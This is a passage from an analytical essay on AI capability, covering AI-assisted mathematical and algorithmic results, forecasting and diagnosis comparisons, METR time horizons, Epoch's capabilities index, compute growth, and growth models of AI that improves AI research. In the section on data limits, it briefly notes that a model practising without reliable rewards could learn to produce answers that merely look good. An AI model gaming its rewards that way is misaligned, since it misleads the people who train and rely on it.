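Skipping unneeded work is an obvious idea, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. It is difficult because each entry depends on many tips, so even a small share of the entries can require almost the whole tree. Claude's version succeeds because it uses Arnold Schönhage's 1981 formula, which calculates two small products at once with ten multiplications. With this formula, each entry has one tip that no other entry needs and shares the rest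 with many entries, so much of the tree goes unused when only a sparse set of entries is wanted.

This is an unusually direct comparison with experts, because two leading specialists had looked in almost the same place. The ingredients were more than forty years old, and the new step was seeing that a neglected formula had the right pattern. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, and worked out its consequences for dozens of other problems. They left out slightly faster versions they had generated with Claude, because those were much more complicated.

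The lead is large as a discovery, but the algorithm's gain in speed is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring the algorithm's enormous overhead. The simplest version of the theorem also requires N to be at least D^18, so a table with only four columns would need about 69 billion rows.

In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. They extended it to sums of any odd number of terms above three, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another of the field's assumptions and cites an OpenAI preprint of October 25, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. That hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find settings that make a logical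 formula true. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had suggested weeks before that preprint that problems of this kind might require other techniques.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasters can't prove their predictions in advance, but the predictions can be checked against later events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

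*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a less dramatic result from a separate comparison, which pitted a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by about 20 points.

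If these points follow Metaculus's usual logarithmic scoring, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. The bots therefore closed almost the whole gap within a year but have not yet pulled ahead, though it may not be possible to do much better than the professionals on such questions.

The two results are compatible. The Cup ranks individual entrants, and the winner of a large contest usually needs some luck. A team's combined forecast is harder to beat because its members' errors partly cancel out. The comparison between teams is therefore better evidence about the typical gap.

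AI can still make serious forecasting errors. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Among other mistakes, Claude did not consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. A single bad forecast is weak evidence of average accuracy, but a person who knew why people ask such questions might have avoided this error.

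### Diagnosing patients and tracking hurricanes

AI has a much clearer lead in a study of medical diagnosis that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reports these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct | Lead in percentage points | Physicians' errors for each AI error |
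|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 | 3.8 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 | 2.7 |

MAI-DxO had a larger lead on the very hard cases mainly because the physicians did worse on them, while its own accuracy was about the same on both kinds of case. The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases, so better recall of facts does not fully explain the machine's lead there.

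Those cases also put people at a disadvantage, because a generalist would normally call in a specialist for such a patient. The study therefore doesn't show that AI beats the best available human diagnosis. A simulation leaves out parts of the job, such as noticing how ill a patient looks or winning the patient's trust. The study measured performance at only one point in time, so it can't show whether AI's lead is growing.

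*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths better than the center did, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, but predicted their strength only about as well.

*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. This extra day of warning is a gain over earlier models, not over human forecasters.

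The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, so Lowry's figures compare AI alone with people who also use AI. The forecasters could have copied the model's forecasts, but their changes apparently made the five-day forecasts of storms' paths worse on average. The figures cover only part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change the result, but they show that access to a better model does not guarantee an equally good forecast.

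### Ordinary work at a research group

AI's results are very different on ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026), which the group published three days before Alpöge's announcement.

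Staff graded the work by hand against that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

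A score of 82% may not be far from the standard, and Epoch's employees chose the tasks and the grading. They are probably better than most people at their own jobs, and they know their colleagues' unwritten expectations. An employee from another research group might also miss the standard at first. But the complaint about first attempts and reused ideas concerns the same originality that the mathematical results seem to demonstrate, and has little to do with office habits.

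### Whether quick checks explain the uneven lead

One explanation for this contrast is that some answers are much easier to check than others. The table compares the domains by how soon somebody can tell whether an answer is right.

| Domain | Latest result | Change over time | How soon a check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an expert with AI | From a first somewhat famous problem to the most famous one in six months | About a day, by computer |
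| Algorithms | AI found a method that specialists had missed | First reduction of either exponent in decades | By computer, once someone has written the proof in Lean |
| Diagnosis | AI ahead by 33 to 47 points | One study only | At once in simulated cases |
| Hurricane paths | AI ahead by up to 30% | One partial season | Within five days |
| World events | Tie with professionals | Professionals' lead fell from about 20 points to almost none in a year | Weeks or months |
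| Epoch's research work | AI below the employee standard | One test only | No definite answer, so people must judge |

With a quick check, developers can automatically reward a model for right answers during training, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. During use, the model can also try many approaches and discard the failures. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The failures waste only computing power if a reliable check can filter them out. Otherwise, somebody must find the good answer among thousands of bad ones, and Epoch's test suggests that models are poor judges of their own work.

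In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that the skill won't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

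The order of the table supports the explanation, but it covers only six domains, which also differ in other ways. The physicians were generalists, while the forecasters were selected professionals. The Riemann proof came from a person working with AI, while Epoch tested models without human help. Quick checks also make AI's wins easier to recognize, which may explain some of its apparent advantage in checkable fields. If an AI had written the world's best business plan in November, nobody could have confirmed it by the next day.

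AI may advance fastest where answers can be checked quickly, but models must also be able to find a right answer at least occasionally. In August, Claude failed to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Lean could have checked one.

The Riemann proof is a better comparison because the subject and the people stay the same. A computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. The original proof was confirmed valid in a day, but it was almost unreadable, and mathematicians were still working to understand it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version ran to 60,000 pages and that Alpöge thought most of it unnecessary. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with three AI models, but two days after the announcement it still relied on thirteen unproved statements.

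This also helps reconcile the Riemann proof with the research ideas that lost their lead once specialists carried them out. In mathematics, checking filters out attractive ideas that don't work. AI may therefore produce many poor ideas in both fields and still look far more creative in mathematics.

Some problems whose answers are hard to check can become easy to check with better tools. Nobody could have checked 17 million lines of proof by hand, and the check took a day only because people had spent years building Lean and its library. Better simulations or automatic tests could do the same for parts of engineering and biology. Answers that depend on taste, or on events many years away, will be much harder to make easy to check.

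## Capability trend lines and how far they can be extended

Most of those comparisons test AI only once or twice, so they cannot show how fast it is improving. To estimate the rate, researchers plot the same measure for models released over several years, and forecasters extend the line. The best-known measures are the length of the tasks a model can complete, a combined score on many tests, and the amount of computation available to AI developers.

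### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in this human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

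METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires and times professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people usually attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

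METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour will complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks.

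These percentages average very uneven results. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table shows how the time horizon has grown. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which credits The Information.

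| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

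The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026 METR put it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) from this update.

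Estimates for the newest models are the least certain. In the 228-task suite, only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, little data remains for fitting the curve, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

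The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the times recorded for people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but an error that affects every task equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

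### Why twice the horizon is not twice the ability

Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 in the length of tasks AI could complete came from moving through this easier range.

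Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A higher score usually means a better model, but the difference between two scores cannot show how much better. If he is right, "exponential progress" and "hitting a wall" each describe a particular scale rather than ability itself.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats growth in the length of tasks AI can do as growth in capability. It extends the seven-month doubling time and concludes that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra is already about 700 times as capable as GPT-4, because it can do tasks that take people a 40-hour week, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. That increase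 is impressive, but it is a ratio of how long the tasks take people, not of how capable the models are.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids depending on a single set of tasks. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope a, then choose the values that best reproduce the known scores:

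expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Even if two models never took the same test, researchers can compare them through other models that took both of their tests, much as Elo ratings compare chess players who have never played each other. When models master a test, researchers can extend the scale with harder tests.

Nguyen and Fithian point out a disadvantage of the index, which is that it has no external unit. An engineer can interpret a time horizon of five hours, but an index score only ranks a model relative to others. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so a 20% higher score does not mean that a model is 20% more capable.

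Changes in slope over time are more meaningful and suggest that progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that Epoch's index has risen faster since 2024. In November METR examined Anthropic's own version of the index, which included unreleased Anthropic models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The recent trend is about 29 points a year.

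That estimate rests on few models, and the same data points fit more than one explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A single jump would add a fixed amount to future scores, while a steeper slope would add more each year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

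### Ten times more effective compute each year

Effective compute measures what goes into AI rather than what comes out. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates:

- Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Better algorithms reach the same performance with a third of the computation, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware.

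Multiplying the three rates gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which is rounded down to ten. The first two rates alone give 3.75, close to the fourfold annual growth in computation for the largest training runs.

Small changes in these rates have large effects when they compound. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as six times a year, which would raise the product to 22.5. If spending stopped growing and the other two rates held, the product would be 4.5. Over five years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1,800 at 4.5 times a year, 100,000 at Genewein and colleagues' rate, and 5.8 million at 22.5 times a year.

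These numbers measure computation, so they are a better guide to cost than to ability. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall about fourfold each year, even without growth in spending. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford results that only a leading laboratory can afford now, even if the best models never improved.

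### The record of extending the lines

Forecasts that simply extended the time-horizon trend have mostly been too low. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* said that if the trend of the past six years continued for another two to four years, AI agents could do a wide range of week-long tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week in less than two years. That is 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour, or a little over five doublings, so each doubling took about four months instead of the earlier trend's seven.

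Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also forecast too little progress. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. She had already raised this estimate above the long-run trend. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. November's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

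Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than half that. Developers had greatly increased the kind of training he had expected to produce a jump, yet progress was only somewhat faster than before.

Capability trend lines may hold because companies plan their spending on chips and data centres years ahead, and because many small improvements in algorithms add up to a smoother trend than a few breakthroughs would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation) as inputs with predictive value.

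People chose the best-known capability charts partly because the lines were straight. A measure that rose for two years and then flattened would not have become famous, so the well-known trends make progress look more predictable than it is. METR's time-horizon trend is better evidence because it kept rising after publication, but the data since then cover less than two years.

How far ahead a forecast goes also matters. The table starts with tasks that take a person a working week and compares growth at METR's long-run doubling time with growth at the recent one.

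| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 years | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| 3 years | 35 weeks | About 20 years |

After one year the two forecasts differ by a factor of three, and after three years by a factor of about 30. Both assume the trend stays exponential, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### A curve with a ceiling looks exponential at first

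Growth in a finite world usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens as it approaches a limit. In a simple version, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the distance already covered. If the curve starts at 1 and has a limit of 100, its value after n doubling periods is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−n)).

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Curve with a limit of 100 |
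|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three periods, the exponential curve is only about 7% above the limited one, and no existing measure of AI ability is precise enough to detect the difference. After seven, the exponential is 2.3 times higher, and the limited curve is already past its halfway point. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was also 2.3 times its best estimate, so a single measurement with that much uncertainty might not distinguish the curves even then. Measurements of several models would reveal the bend sooner.

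Early measurements are even less useful for estimating the limit. If the limit were 1,000 instead of 100, the curve would reach 7.9 after three periods and 31 after five, almost the same as the exponential. METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to time horizons. When all the data come from the early part of the curve, small changes in the data greatly change the estimated limit.

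Exponential growth in AI ability must end somewhere, even though it has not slowed so far, but it need not end soon. If the limit is a thousand times higher than today's level, growth could continue almost unchanged for several more years. Forecasters cannot tell from the shape of the trend when it will bend, so they need to look at what drives it.

### When a test runs out of room

Some trend lines flatten because of the test rather than the models. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of difficult questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools such as web search. The tools probably explain part of the increase.

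A score of 8% means about 0.09 right answers for each wrong one, and 74.2% means about 2.9. That ratio grew about 33-fold in 22 months. If it grew 33-fold again in the next 22 months, the score would reach 99%. The gain would be only 25 percentage points, compared with 66 before, so the line would flatten even though the ratio kept growing at the same rate.

In practice nobody could accurately measure a gain from 97% to 99% on a test, because a few questions with wrong or ambiguous answers are enough to hide it. Researchers call a test saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that leading tests often saturate within two years of release. Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability.

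Saturation can therefore hide a growing lead. Tracking a trend for long requires new tests, which can themselves change the trend. When METR went from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Lee (2026) warned in the April article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

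### Best performance and reliable performance

Difficult exams show what a model can do at its best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, instead tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, each based on one that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The five averaged 86% when an answer counted as correct only if the model was also right on repeated tries and close variants of the question.

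A failure rate of 2% to 4% thus became 14%. For comparison, someone with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. The models' errors, however, are concentrated in certain areas. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text. More computation when answering may therefore widen AI's lead in mathematics without fixing these simple errors.

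The length of a time horizon also depends on the success rate required. With the β of 0.6 from the earlier illustration, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because that would take many more tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result. It finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

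Whether the 50% figure is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing power, but a failed treatment can harm a patient.

### Tidy tasks and real work

AI models have much shorter time horizons on work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from Epoch's index. At 80% success, Naam estimates the September horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both kinds of task.

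Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's line would predict. This slower growth weakens the forecast more than the low level does. If real work only lowered the line, the trend would reach each point later by a fixed amount, but with a flatter slope the delay keeps growing.

Four months at one company is a short record, and the comparison isn't entirely fair. The 26.7 hours was converted from index scores rather than measured. Real requests can be vague or impossible, and nobody has reported how often an employee would succeed at them on the first attempt. Still, METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they need no knowledge of a particular company and a program can score the answers. In its follow-up research, performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead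 of relying on a program's score.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of these designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test takes some creative strategy, so this result counts against the claim that AI's lead in mathematics will soon extend to everything else. Epoch AI similarly found that models fell short of its employees' standard on research work.

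METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, each with its own starting level. This suggests that fields where AI is weaker may follow the same path later. But researchers can measure time horizons mostly in fields with clear answers, so the finding provides little evidence about judgement.

### Data, money, power and chips

The trends could slow if any of their main inputs runs short, and text is the most obvious candidate. A common rule in training language models is to increase the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. The computation needed is roughly proportional to their product, so fourfold annual growth in computation requires the amount of text to double each year, which is much faster than people write good new text.

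Genewein and colleagues think that human text may be replaced relatively smoothly by data that models generate themselves, by practising in simulations or in the real world. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it needed no human games. But a model that practises research strategy or diplomacy has no source of rewards as reliable as the result of a game, and could learn to produce answers that merely look good.

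This kind of practice also needs computation. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will give a temporary boost. A developer that spends 1% of its computation on this practice can increase that amount tenfold by adding only 9% to its total computation. Once the share reaches half, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total computation, and progress should then slow to the rate at which computing power grows.

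Money sets a firmer limit. If developers spent $500 billion on hardware in one year and that spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach nearly $20 trillion after four years and $49 trillion after five, about 40% of what the world economy now produces in a year. Investment cannot keep growing at its recent rate for another decade, whatever AI can do, but it could for a few more years if AI earned enough to justify it.

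Shortages of power and chips may limit growth sooner. A company can double its budget in a day, but building a chip factory, power station or grid connection takes years. These delays are easier to foresee than most obstacles to AI progress, and companies can partly plan around them by building early. A shortage would slow growth, but existing computers could still run better models.

The main counterargument to all of these limits is that efficiency could keep improving. Even if spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms improving at their recent rates would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. A thousandfold increase would then take about four and a half years, compared with three at the current rate. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow algorithmic progress too.

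### Why human level is not a special point on the line

Nothing changes inside a training run when a model passes the best person. Chess programs passed every human rating in 2006 and kept improving at about the same average rate. This is a good argument against expecting progress to stop at human level, but it doesn't show that the same speed will continue, because some causes of progress depend on people.

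Capability trends depend partly on the supply of examples and graders. Above human level there are few expert solutions to copy, and experts may not recognise a better answer, so progress should slow in fields that rely on human judgement. Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research that produces better AI, which would change the cause of the trend from that point on.

The time horizon also becomes harder to interpret. No point on METR's chart marks human level. METR calculates human completion times only from successful attempts, although skilled people also often fail at long tasks. Including their failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. The chart therefore doesn't show whether a model that completes half of week-long tasks already does better than the professionals METR hires.

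Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they can't measure tasks that even the best people can't complete. Nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years without AI, so it has no human completion time. A system that could complete half the tasks of any given length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its ability would be finite and it would fail the other half. The trend line could therefore rise sharply without any sudden gain in ability.

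Epoch's index does not depend on how long tasks take people, but it does require tests that models still fail, and people can write such tests only for problems they can solve or check. Past that point, extending the trend line requires tasks that can be scored automatically, such as proofs, working programs and contests between models. Results on those tasks can show that new models are better than old ones, as chess ratings do, but not how far ahead of people the models are at everything else.

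## Models of AI that improves AI

People did most of the research behind those trend lines, although AI now does part of it. If AI takes over the rest, progress could speed up, because each better system would help develop the next one sooner. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, is the main theoretical reason to expect AI's lead over people to grow faster and faster. Whether that happens depends on a few quantities that researchers can estimate only roughly.

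### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, because each machine could then design a better one.

The argument includes no estimate of how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that full automation of AI research may not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if research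 runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

Good's starting condition is also stricter than necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement loop can run through an organisation in which people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers all contribute to the next system, so no single program has to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvement amplifies itself when the feedback is strong enough, whatever the system's level of intelligence.

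An intelligence explosion could begin before AI surpasses people at creative strategy, if AI is very good at the routine parts of AI research. It might also never begin. Irving John Good thought that people had the advantage in imagination and machines in routine calculation, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

### What digital systems gain from more computing power

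The gap that Genewein and colleagues expect to widen with computing power comes from six advantages of digital systems over biological ones.

| Advantage | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | Today's models can already read several books in seconds, and could take in and produce more |
| Speed of thinking | Each step takes less time, or the system follows more lines of thought at once |
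| Memory | The system can keep more in mind and reach it faster |
| Moving between machines | The system can switch to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running |
| Exact copying | More copies can run at once, each with everything the original has learned |
| Shared experience | Copies can learn from each other's records, or directly pool the changes that learning makes to their networks |

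The ability to copy AI matters most for research. A university needs years to train a scientist, but a company that has trained one good AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Training takes far more computation than running a copy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the computers used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies.

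However, the first AI to match human experts may need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

Copies of an AI system tend to have the same blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical systems can be much smarter than one of them. Sharing experience also has limits, because a system that only studies records of another's decisions can misunderstand what caused the results.

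They distinguish three ways in which AI can improve itself:

- It can design better AI programs, training methods and chips.
- It can produce knowledge, tools and data that later systems use. AlphaZero did this when it learned from its own games without any change to its basic design.
- Groups of AI systems can specialise, as people do, and use the time and resources they save to support more specialists.

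Growth models mostly cover the first of these.

### A model of software that improves itself

Economists describe research with a model that Charles I. Jones developed in 1995. Applied to AI, it can be written as:

growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

S is software efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half as much computation. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures the returns to extra effort. At a = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, partly because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, each doubling of S slows progress by about 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

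As long as people do the research, steady progress requires more and more researchers. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of S lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, so S's growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b), and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last.

The table gives two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

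| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Third doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows if a is smaller. If they are equal, every doubling takes 12 months. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 15 years. That is impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then.

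The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take about 34 months in one and 40 in the other, and no current measure of software efficiency is precise enough to detect the difference reliably.

AI's software keeps improving even in the slowing case, so its lead can keep growing without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is required only for the lead to grow faster and faster.

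The initial speed of progress matters as much as whether it then speeds up or slows down. Forethought guesses that full automation could shorten the doubling time for AI software from about six months to one or two. In one of its examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If each doubling instead takes 63% as long as the last, the second takes 19 days and the third 12.

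### From more efficient software to greater ability

S measures efficiency rather than ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's capabilities index that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so steady exponential growth in S adds the same number of points each year. In the accelerating case above, the index would rise at 4.5 points a year during the first doubling and 5.2 during the third. At first, accelerating software progress would therefore be much less visible on this index than the word "explosion" suggests.

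Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, raise the related objection that most of these models increase the number of AI researchers, while most people imagine the researchers becoming smarter. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve very little.

Developers can use better training methods to make a stronger AI system instead of running more copies of an old one. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. The simple model understates the feedback from AI improving AI if greater intelligence is very valuable in research, and overstates it if making AI smarter takes much more effort than making it cheaper.

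### Estimates of the returns to research

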